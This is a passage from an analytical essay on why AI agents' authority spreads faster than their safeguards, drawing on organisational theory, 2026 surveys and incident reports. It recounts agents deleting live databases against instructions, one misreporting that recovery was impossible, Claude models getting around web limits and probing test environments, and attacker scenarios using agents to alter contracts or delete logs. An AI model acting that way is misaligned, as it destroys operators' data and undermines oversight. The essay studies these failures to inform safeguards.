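FoxMeyer's experience most closely resembles what could go wrong with a refund agent. Its systems gave customers credit they were not owed, and for months nobody knew how much. The records that should have revealed the problem came from the same faulty systems. A shop would run the same risk if it judged its agent's refunds only by the agent's notes. Counting the returned kettles in the warehouse would give the shop an independent check.

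Agents are easier to introduce gradually than ERP. A shop can let an agent handle one kind of complaint while clerks deal with the rest, without replacing its order system or keeping two sets of records. Launching an agent everywhere at once, with broad authority, is therefore harder to excuse than Hershey's ERP launch was. Firms also face no fixed deadline like the year 2000 for adopting agents. If they hurry anyway, there must be another reason, such as rivalry, falling prices or pressure from suppliers.

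The comparison is weakest where an agent has to use judgment. ERP systems applied fixed rules, so the same input produced the same result. A rule that gave one customer too much credit would do so every time, which made the error large but also possible to find and correct. An agent may approve one complaint and reject another that means the same thing, and a fraudster can keep rewording a false claim until it succeeds. Testing an ERP system at full volume could show whether it was ready for a firm's normal orders, but the same test of an agent would leave out the people who will try to deceive it once it can pay them.

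## Why authority can spread faster than safeguards

A firm that copies another firm's AI agent may not copy the safeguards that made it reasonably safe. This can happen across an industry only if firms copy how much authority others give their agents and safeguards spread more slowly. Research on older management practices shows how a practice can spread without the parts that made it work. Surveys from 2026 show that many large firms control their agents poorly, but those firms had reasons unrelated to imitation for granting broad authority.

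### Rules on paper

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their structures to gain outsiders' approval. These structures often get in the way of the work, and different outsiders want incompatible things. Organisations cope by decoupling, which means adopting a practice or rule in name while daily work goes on without it. Managers keep goals vague, leave the details to professional staff and avoid inspecting the work closely. This need not involve deceit, because people inside and outside the organisation assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

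Suppose a shop's written policy requires a clerk to review every refund over $100, and its AI agent proposes 1,000 of them a month. A proper review takes five minutes, so the clerk needs 83 hours a month. If the shop allows only 20, each refund gets 72 seconds, and the clerk will probably approve most of them without reading the complaint, though the shop can still show the policy to its insurer.

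Decoupling can also make an agent safer than it looks, as when another shop announces an autonomous agent but still has clerks check every payment. Both shops would mislead an imitator, one by announcing more authority than its agent has and the other by writing a policy that overstates its safeguards. A competitor that believed both would let its own agent pay refunds without review and expect a written policy to keep the agent safe.

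### Quality programmes in hospitals

*Customization or conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to compare early and late adopters of total quality management, one of the fashionable techniques that Staw and Epstein also studied. In a total quality management programme, staff measure how often their work goes wrong, look for the causes and change their procedures. Early adopters tailored the techniques to make their hospitals more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up the standard programme.

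The hospital study by Westphal and colleagues is better evidence than the history of civil service reform, from which Tolbert and Zucker could only infer a search for legitimacy. It examined the form of each hospital's programme and its consequences for both efficiency and legitimacy. However, a hospital could win approval with a standard programme and also run better because of it. Later adopters may also have chosen the standard form because others had already tried it and consultants knew how to install it.

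Dayos fitted its agent to its own work by scoring IT requests by risk before letting the agent resolve about 60% of them alone. Another firm could let its agent resolve the same share without scoring the requests first. If that agent could reset administrators' passwords, an attacker might get it to reset one and take control of the firm's systems.

Conformity would also spread safeguards if they were part of the standard form. If every consultant's template for a refund agent included a $100 limit and an independent fraud check, late adopters that never thought about fraud could be safer than early ones that designed their own systems. The hospital study supports the idea that late adopters copy a practice's standard form, but it can't show whether the standard form of an agent will include broad authority, good safeguards or both.

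To find out whether safeguards have kept pace with agents' authority, researchers would have to look past official descriptions. *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* (Zbaracki, 1998) used in-depth interviews to compare the rhetoric about quality programmes with the reality in several organisations. A similar study of agents could interview both clerks and managers and compare their accounts with the permissions in the firm's systems.

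### How a gap could open

Authority could spread faster than safeguards in four steps.

1. Other firms see the agent but not its safeguards. A shop can announce its agent, and customers notice when refunds arrive in a minute. The shop has good reason to keep its fraud checks secret, since a description would help fraudsters.
2. The benefit of a safeguard is a loss that does not happen. A manager can count the hours an agent saved last month, but not the false refunds that nobody attempted because of a check.
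3. The shop pays for the safeguard at once. It needs staff time and software before the agent has saved anything, and the launch may have to wait.
4. A written policy earns approval without changing the agent's permissions. If lenders and customers ask only whether the shop has a policy, writing one is much cheaper than rebuilding its access controls.

In the earlier example, better safeguards cut the monthly chance of a $2 million loss from 8% to 1%, preventing an average of $140,000 in losses a month. Suppose they cost $30,000 a month. In 92 months out of 100, a shop without them suffers no loss and saves the $30,000. After six months, about 61 of every 100 unprotected shops will still have had no loss, and each of their managers can point to $180,000 in savings.

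The second and third steps don't require other firms. A shop with no competitors and no interest in its reputation could still neglect safeguards, because their cost is certain and their benefit is invisible. It would have even less reason to pay for them if customers bore some of the harm. Imitation contributes when a firm can see that others have agents but can't see how they control them, or when it writes a policy because others have one.

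Safeguards could catch up in several ways. Other firms learn from a well-publicised failure what was missing. Insurers can ask for an agent's logs instead of the firm's written policy on agents. Vendors can build spending limits and record-keeping into the agent, so a firm that copies another's purchase also gets some protection.

### What adequate safeguards would include

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The guidance provides a standard independent of companies that sell agents or security products. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It advises firms to widen an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and to be ready to narrow them after a failure. It also says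 that people should decide which actions need approval, and that an agent should take no high-impact action without it.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", rather than to imitate other firms. It checks these permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, changes contracts and approves payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the attacker is acting under the agent's identity, which makes the logs look normal.

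In another scenario, an agent that installs software updates has permission to write to almost any file. An insider with no special privileges asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A rule that allowed it to install updates but not delete logs would have prevented the deletion with little burden on the organisation.

The agencies acknowledge that standards for agents are immature and that current evaluation methods can miss serious security problems. A firm could therefore follow all of their advice and still not know how safe its agent is. A firm that does less than they recommend also hasn't necessarily adopted agents prematurely, since doing less might be reasonable for a shop that could lose at most $500,000.

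GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports later Australian advice on agents that defend computer networks. The advice is to give these agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance methods mature. Cyber defence is a stricter test of the agencies' view than a refund agent would be, because defenders may have to respond to an attack within minutes and so have a strong reason to hurry.

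### What large firms report

In September 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm. EMA ran the survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents and so benefits when firms worry about them. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. All of these organisations were using or evaluating agents, and 46% were already extending them across several departments.

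The table compares some of the safeguards that the six agencies recommend with the closest answers in EMA's survey.

| Recommended safeguard | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Give each agent only the access its task needs | 32.7% did this |
| Check an agent's permission each time it acts | 34.2% did this |
| Give every agent its own identity | 54.5% required and enforced this |
| Keep a register of all agents | 47% had no reliable inventory |
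| Stop unexpected behaviour quickly | 32.2% could do so automatically within minutes |
| Keep complete logs | Just over 46% could not easily produce an agent's records for the past 30 days |

Even if these 202 organisations were a random sample of large organisations, each figure could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction. An error of that size would not change the overall finding much, because on most of these measures, between a third and two thirds of organisations lacked something that the agencies consider basic.

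The most direct sign of decoupling is in the answers about identity. While 54.5% of organisations enforced separate identities for agents, another 32.2% required them but did not consistently enforce the rule. That means about 37% of the organisations with the rule enforced it inconsistently. Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, concluded about agents in general that "the gap is between what's written down and what's enforced."

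The survey also found that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited access to what the task required. So at least 61% were confident without having this safeguard. Cequence's press release omits the words "at least somewhat", which makes respondents sound more confident than they were. Those who were only somewhat confident may have known that their controls were incomplete.

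The 65% in Mascellino's headline is less alarming than it sounds because it covers any occasion on which an agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. TechInformed reports that 36% of respondents described a near miss that staff caught, while 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. Just over a third knew of no case in which an agent had exceeded its limits, but some of their organisations may have missed one, since nearly half of all respondents had no reliable list of their agents.

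Outsiders would rarely have noticed such behaviour either, since only seven of the 202 organisations said they most often first learned of it from a customer or partner. Competitors deciding whether to copy these organisations would probably know even less, which fits the first step of the proposed mechanism.

Survey figures vary widely with the questions asked. In one survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceeded their intended permissions, and 16% were highly confident that they could detect agent-specific threats. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions and 66% reported clear limits on what agents could do, yet 65% had experienced at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Reviewing permissions evidently doesn't prevent every incident, though some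 organisations may have started reviewing them in response to an incident.

Written policies are less common than the fourth step of the mechanism would suggest. If a policy wins approval with little effort, most firms should have one, whatever their agents can do. Business Wire reports that in the first Cloud Security Alliance survey, 50% of respondents had at least partly documented their policies on agents, but only 31% had formally adopted one. BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness* describes a separate EMA study in which 79% of organisations without a written policy on agents said they had gone ahead with agents anyway. Many firms may therefore have adopted agents without safeguards or a written policy, perhaps because nobody had asked for either.

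The largest of these surveys is also the hardest to apply to agents. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and Pogorelec (2026) reported the results in November in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. Pogorelec does not name a sponsor but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI.

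In the survey, 59% of respondents said their teams' virtual agents and other conversational AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. For robotic process automation, which largely means older scripts, 56% said the same. A script that pays refunds by fixed rules would count as autonomous in this survey, even though it exercises no judgment. The 59% therefore doesn't measure how many companies have given broad authority to agents in particular.

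The same respondents seemed to care about safeguards. Governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45%, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. But 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorisation for their company to stay competitive. Of those, 91% also wanted a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI. Some of them may have wanted stricter control, but "more effective" could also mean quicker approval.

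Among companies that had deployed AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of agents' permissions. Pogorelec gives no figures for slower companies, which may have had such problems just as often, so these percentages are not strong evidence against haste.

Other surveys suggest that security concerns are holding agents back. 24x7's *Cybersecurity concerns slow AI agent adoption, report finds* describes a survey by Apono, which sells access-management software. In it, 98% of cyber security respondents said such concerns had slowed deployments, added reviews or reduced the scope of projects involving agents and other autonomous systems. Even one added review would count, so the figure doesn't show how much authority companies withheld, but it makes it unlikely that most granted authority without any resistance.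 Okta, which also sells access-control software, found in its *Survey* that 80% of decision-makers were concerned about agents with too much access.

All of these figures describe a single moment, so they can't show whether authority is spreading faster than safeguards. Suppose that 20% of firms let agents act alone in 2025 and half of those had good safeguards. If 50% of firms let agents act alone a year later and 80% of those had good safeguards, a survey in the second year would still find many unprotected agents, even though the share of all firms with unprotected agents had stayed at 10%. To show that authority is spreading faster, researchers would have to ask the same firms about both authority and safeguards at least twice.

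### Safeguards that developers are still building

Some safeguards may lag behind agents because they are still unfinished. Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused some training after incidents in cyber security tests. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards for those tests, and in one case another company's misconfigured test environment gave a model access to the internet.

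Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitoring system the company added by the end of August 2026. The system looks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape it, or unexpectedly get internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent tests and found that models had taken advantage of several configuration mistakes, though none of these incidents compromised outside systems.

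In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had used link shorteners to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

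The shortened web addresses show why a written limit may not be enough to restrain an agent. A shop might cap its agent's refunds at $100 and find that the agent has paid a customer's $180 claim in two parts, each within the cap, without a clerk seeing the claim. The shop would need to limit the total paid on each order, and perhaps to each customer, but it might not think of this until after the first split payment.

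Anthropic said that the cases it reported in October had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier security incidents. It tests its models unusually hard and publishes some of what it finds, so its reports don't indicate how often a retailer's agent would misbehave. But they show that a developer with far more expertise than most of its customers was still finding gaps in its controls in late 2026. A retailer that copies a competitor's agent may therefore need some safeguards that no one has developed yet.

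Technical immaturity explains only some of the gaps in the 2026 surveys, though. IT departments have long limited what employees and ordinary software can access, kept inventories of their systems, and cancelled the accounts of people who leave. Cancelling an agent's credentials requires no new technology either. In EMA's survey, organisations had paused indefinitely or formally ended about 30% of their pilots with agents, yet according to EMA many of these pilots had left working credentials behind.

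### Other reasons for broad authority

A refund agent needs access to order records and payments, so usefulness can explain much of its authority, but it can't easily explain access the agent never uses. If a shop's agent has permission to use 12 systems but used only four of them in three months, according to its logs, usefulness might account for those four and perhaps one or two others needed in rare cases. Imitation would be a better explanation for the rest if similar shops granted more unused access when their competitors had announced agents with greater independence.

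Approving every step is also tedious. At 30 seconds each, approving 10,000 refunds a month takes 83 hours, and a manager who sees clerks accept nearly all of them may reasonably stop requiring approval for small ones. This would happen just as easily in an organization without competitors, such as a tax office or a monopoly. To test whether tedium is the main problem, a software vendor could make approval quicker for a random half of its customers, for example by grouping similar refunds on one screen. Those customers should keep human approval for longer if tedium is the main problem, but quicker approval should make little difference if they are following their competitors.

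Product defaults could spread broad authority for AI agents without anyone choosing it, much as ERP software spread standard procedures. Suppose a vendor lowers the default spending limit for new customers' agents from $500 to $50 on 1 June. Customers who joined in May should have faced similar competitors and prices to those who joined in June, so if the two groups' limits still differ a year later, the default probably caused the difference.

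Defaults can also work together with imitation. A shop might buy an agent because its competitor has one, then keep the vendor's default $500 limit. Premature authority could therefore spread through imitation even if no firm copied another's permissions. In that case, the easiest correction might be for a few vendors to change their default settings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and consult a person by default when a situation is uncertain.

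In many organisations, managers may not have granted the authority at all. In the first Cloud Security Alliance survey, 54% of respondents reported between one and 100 unapproved agents. That figure does not distinguish one programmer's experiment from 100 agents spread across a company. Still, only 15% of respondents said that at least 76% of their agents had a defined owner, so many organisations could not easily identify who was responsible for their agents.

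If a firm's managers did not know it was using agents, the firm cannot have copied its competitors' policy on them. Its employees may have been copying friends at other companies or just trying to finish their work. Researchers could distinguish these cases by finding out who set up each agent, where they got the idea, and whether the firm kept the agent after discovering it. A manager who discovers an unapproved agent and keeps it because competitors have similar ones is imitating them, even though an employee set up the agent.

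Better agents may also have earned more trust. If a shop raises its agent's limit from $50 to $100 after three months without a serious mistake, it is broadly following the staged approach that the agencies recommend. Its limit should then depend on its own results, rising after good months and falling after bad ones, and should not change when a competitor makes an announcement. A shop that raises its limit after a competitor's announcement, while its own error rate is unchanged, would fit the imitation argument.

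A firm can trust an agent too early even without imitating other firms, because a short record of good results is weak evidence about rare mistakes. If a shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds without a serious error, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.3%. At 10,000 refunds a month, that could still mean up to 30 serious errors. The record is even weaker evidence of how the agent will handle fraudsters who have not yet tried to deceive it, and the shop may have to build a new record when the vendor replaces the underlying model.

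The experiments on AI investment measured adoption and spending, and the 2026 survey figures describe firms' own controls. Neither shows whether a firm gave its agents more authority because other firms had, so neither tests the second premise. An experiment could test it by dividing firms that already use agents into three groups. The first group would learn how many similar firms use agents. The second would also learn how many of those firms let agents act without approval. The third would learn both facts and which safeguards those firms have.

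Six months later, researchers would check the agents' actual permissions and logs instead of asking managers about their plans. If firms in the second group had changed their agents' authority to match what they had learned about their peers, and firms in the first had not, this would indicate that firms copy the authority their peers give to agents. If firms in the third group had also added safeguards, safeguards would be weak partly because firms can't see those of their peers, and publishing them would help. If permissions in all three groups stayed the same while safeguards remained weak, tedium, defaults and cost would be more likely explanations.

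## Agent rollouts that failed or were reversed

Surveys count incidents with AI agents, but they rarely show how an incident happened or whether a safeguard would have prevented it. Companies, customers and journalists have described five cases from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to check. In three, an agent deleted data or interrupted a service because it was able to do more than it should have been. In the other two, a company relied on an AI system to replace customer service staff and then found it still needed people.

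News reports often describe two kinds of problem as AI failures, but they need different remedies. If a shop's agent pays false refunds overnight, a spending limit would reduce the loss. If the agent doesn't solve customers' problems and they go elsewhere, the shop needs better answers or more clerks. Only the first kind of failure bears directly on the fourth premise of the imitation argument, that failures follow when firms give agents authority before safeguards are ready.

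### Replit

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, meaning change nothing, but it deleted the live database. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry dates the incident to 18 July. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and that the agent had also invented about 4,000 user accounts.

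The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. The missing safeguard was a separate development database, which required no new research and would have let the agent make mistakes without touching live data. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's staff worked over the weekend and began to introduce this separation almost at once.

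Replit already had a way to undo the damage. According to its documentation, which The Stack quoted, restoring an earlier version of a project also reversed changes to the database. But the agent told Lemkin that this would not work, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. A customer who believed the agent might have lost it for good. FoxMeyer's faulty records had caused a similar problem.

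The lasting loss was small. Replit gave Lemkin a refund, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making any. Replit's original design had given the agent broad authority by default for every customer, an example of how such authority spreads through a vendor's default settings.

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials did not match, it searched other files and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's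 data. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held both the live database and the backups.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also delete data. PocketOS never decided to let an agent delete its database. It had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

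When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Its answer is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model can write a plausible but false account of a mistake. The command the agent ran and the token it used are better evidence, and they show that the written rules did not restrict what it could do.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) put the outage at more than 30 hours. According to Good Morning America, Crane wrote on Sunday that Railway's chief executive had recovered the data within 30 minutes of finding out about the loss. PocketOS and its customers lost a weekend's work rather than the three months of data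 Crane had first feared losing.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that someone who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent used Railway's API, which lets other programs send it commands, and where deletions took effect immediately. In another post, Abdelwahab showed a function in Railway's software that could delete a volume either at once or after a delay, depending on its settings. Railway had therefore already built the safeguard but had not applied it to the API, which agents were likely to use.

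Railway also had some warning. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help recovering a database from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the API were permanent and had no grace period. The reply is undated, but it describes how the API worked before Railway changed it in response to the PocketOS case.

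Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab wrote that customers could already create tokens for a single project, but conceded that the process did not make that option obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work needed.

PocketOS could have protected itself in either case by keeping a recent backup with another company. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deleted its backups, so PocketOS could have known it needed one elsewhere. Crane has contacted lawyers and Railway wants to keep its customers, so each had a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API.

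### Amazon's Kiro

Part of a service run by Amazon's cloud business went down in December 2025, but the outage became public only in February 2026. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, the agent deleted and recreated the whole environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an outage had affected a tool for managing costs.

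Amazon publicly replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said someone had set up an access role incorrectly, which could happen with any developer tool. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also called the newspaper's report of a second incident in its cloud business "entirely false".

The two explanations are compatible. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected. The overly broad permissions allowed Kiro to delete a live system, and it chose that drastic way to solve its problem. An engineer with the same permissions would probably have hesitated to do so.

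OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) classifies the event as an AI malfunction. The entry comes from a monitor that uses AI to generate its explanations. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) argues more generally that calling an agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it got the power to cause harm. On that view, Amazon's explanation is more useful than calling the event a malfunction, because it identifies what the company could fix. Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems.

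Whether the engineer or the agent was to blame matters little for the fourth premise. The agent had more authority than Amazon intended, and Amazon failed in this case to enforce its two-person approval rule, which should have caught the mistake.

### Agents that only gave advice

An agent can also contribute to a failure without making the harmful change itself. In one week in March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious failures, one of which kept customers from paying or seeing prices for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that the contributing factors listed in an internal note included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

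Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who used AI. But according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, the company temporarily made changes harder to release on about 335 of its most important retail systems.

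The same month, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, Futurism reported. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For about two hours, engineers could see internal data they had no permission to view, including records related to users, according to DigiconAsia. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

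In both cases a person had to act before the agent's output caused damage, so neither is good evidence that an agent had too much authority, although Meta's agent should not have posted without approval. Both cases show the limits of relying on human approval. For example, if a shop clerk who must approve each refund reads only the agent's summary of an old returns policy and doesn't check the current one, the approval adds very little protection.

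### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring for most jobs in December 2023 and turned to AI. By May 2024 its chatbot was handling two thirds of customer service requests, the work of 700 full-time agents, according to eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna estimated that the chatbot would add $40 million to its profit that year.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that it would invest in human support again (Fortune, 2025). The change was smaller than many headlines about a return to human staff suggested. Klarna planned to recruit freelancers to replace the few thousand human agents who already worked for it through outsourcing companies. A spokesperson said that Klarna still would not replace other employees who left.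 Siemiatkowski later said that the company would not rehire people on a large scale, according to ITPro.

March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, likewise reported that Siemiatkowski had clarified his earlier comments. Klarna kept the chatbot and promised that customers could always speak to a person. heise online's *After AI offensive* pointed out that customers had never had to rely on AI alone, since outsourced human agents had been available throughout.

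Klarna gave too little attention to quality, which a company can measure by asking customers whether the chatbot solved their problem. None of these accounts describes a chatbot making an unauthorised payment or deleting anything. Despite Klarna's admission, the chatbot may still have been worth using overall. If, for example, poor service cost Klarna $10 million in lost business and the chatbot saved $40 million, the company was right to use it and could still gain by improving the service. Klarna hasn't published what the lower quality cost it, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

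### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. The bank had told the Finance Sector Union that the bot was reducing the calls staff had to take, but the union disputed this, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

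The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank confirmed to Information Age that it had wrongly decided it no longer needed the 45 jobs. According to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), chief executive Matt Comyn told the Australian Financial Review that the bank had apologised and was letting affected staff choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy.

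The bank had expected the bot to cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Market Online's *'Not redundant': CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). Even that reduction would not obviously have made 45 people unnecessary. If an average call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. Each call would have to take 51 minutes to occupy 45 full-time staff. The bank may have expected the bot to shorten the remaining calls too, or some of the jobs may have been part-time, but the figures should have prompted someone to check.

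The bank's mistake was to cut staff before it had evidence that the bot reduced their work. It could easily have checked by keeping all 45 people for a few more months and counting the calls. Tighter limits on what the bot could do would not have helped. The increase in calls doesn't prove that the bot gave bad service, since customers might have had more reasons to call that month.

The bank could correct its mistake within weeks because most of the people were presumably still there.

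### Widening authority in stages

Dayos comes closest to widening an agent's authority step by step. It sorts its IT requests by risk and may hand more of them to its agent as safeguards improve. Its figures measure how much work the agent does, but not how many mistakes it makes. To show that gradual widening works, a firm would have to publish the agent's error rate at each stage and explain why it moved to the next. Without that information, we can't rule out that Dayos's agent avoided serious trouble only because resetting passwords is easy.

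Railway's own assistant also has limits. Abdelwahab says that it holds every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it and that Railway tests it continually on realistic cases, but gives no test results. Railway's two ways of deleting a volume are a better comparison, because the company and the kind of data were the same in both. If the agent's deletion had been delayed by 48 hours, as deletions through the website were, PocketOS could have cancelled it that afternoon.

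PocketOS's test environment and Amazon's two-person rule both failed to restrict the agents because the agents had access that bypassed these safeguards. Giving an agent more authority in stages protects a firm only if the agent's permissions match its current stage. If a shop announces a $50 limit but gives its agent a manager's login, the agent already has the access meant for the last stage.

A firm can find such gaps before giving an agent real work. PocketOS could have searched the agent's files for tokens and tried each one on a storage volume with no data it needed. Amazon could have asked Kiro to delete a test system and checked whether anyone received a request for approval. These tests would have taken an afternoon, which is the best reason to say that both firms gave their agents authority prematurely, even though neither did so deliberately.

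### How failures become public

Each of the five cases became public because somebody had a reason to talk about it. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses on X, Amazon employees spoke to a newspaper, a union publicised the bank's mistake, and Klarna's chief executive gave an interview. A similar failure would probably have stayed private at a firm with no union, no leaks and a chief executive who didn't discuss it publicly. A successful rollout would probably have stayed private too, unless the firm or its supplier wanted publicity.

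An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds is more likely to make the news than a chatbot that gives slightly worse answers for a year. Yet disappointing projects seem to be common. Fortune cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. We therefore can't infer which kind of failure happens more often from a count of three cases of excess authority and two of poor replacement.

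Larger collections have the same problem. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells data security, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That would be about one case for every 53 firms if 10,000 firms used agents, but one for every 5,300 if a million did. The collection can show what goes wrong, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of agents in use and the number of unreported failures. Surveys partly avoid the problem of unreported failures. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) describes a survey in which most UK firms admitted to such an incident.

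Official filings so far provide little evidence of failed agent rollouts. In the United States, listed companies must report material cyber security incidents to investors. According to *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for 'Shadow AI'* (2026), the first such report connected with unauthorised use of AI came only in 2026, after Community Bank in Pennsylvania found in May that an AI application had exposed customer information. Even that case probably involved an employee using an unapproved AI tool, not an agent acting alone.

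Some reported agent failures may not have involved agents. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the edited second season of a reality show. Gil (2026) repeated the story for an international audience in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that it had postponed the season to 2027. But TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Priestley (2026) reported TV4's denial in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, four days after the first English reports.

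TV4 might prefer to blame a person, and an anonymous source might prefer to blame an agent. In both accounts, a backup had failed, which would have made any deletion more damaging. The case is too uncertain to count for or against the fourth premise.

### Signs of imitation

A case is evidence of imitation only if there is some sign that other firms' example led the firm to give its agents more authority or keep fewer staff.

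| Case | Reasons on record | Sign of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A customer was trying out a new way to build an app | None |
| PocketOS | The founder chose a leading model and followed vendors' advice | None |
| Amazon's Kiro | The company was pressing its engineers to use coding agents | None |
| Klarna | It wanted to cut costs and be among the first to use AI | None, though it may have wanted to impress investors |
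| Commonwealth Bank | It wanted to answer simple questions automatically | None |

Crane comes closest to describing a wave, accusing the whole industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it makes them safe. The day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a new way for agents to use its service, but the agent deleted the data through Railway's older API. Rivalry between vendors could explain the hurry, though Crane gives no evidence about why Railway promoted the new method when it did.

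Some Amazon employees had doubts about the push to use coding agents, according to *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had its own reasons to use the product widely. Pressure from managers might make engineers hasty and less careful about permissions, but that would not show that Amazon was imitating other firms.

Klarna was trying to lead. Siemiatkowski said in 2023 that Klarna should be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Klarna was also cutting costs before going public, so it had good reason to look efficient and modern to investors. This fits Abrahamson's idea that prominent firms adopt new techniques partly to stand out. Klarna's example could also have put pressure on other firms. When it announced in 2024 that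 AI was doing the work of 700 people, shares in the call centre company Teleperformance fell sharply, so investors apparently expected other firms to do the same.

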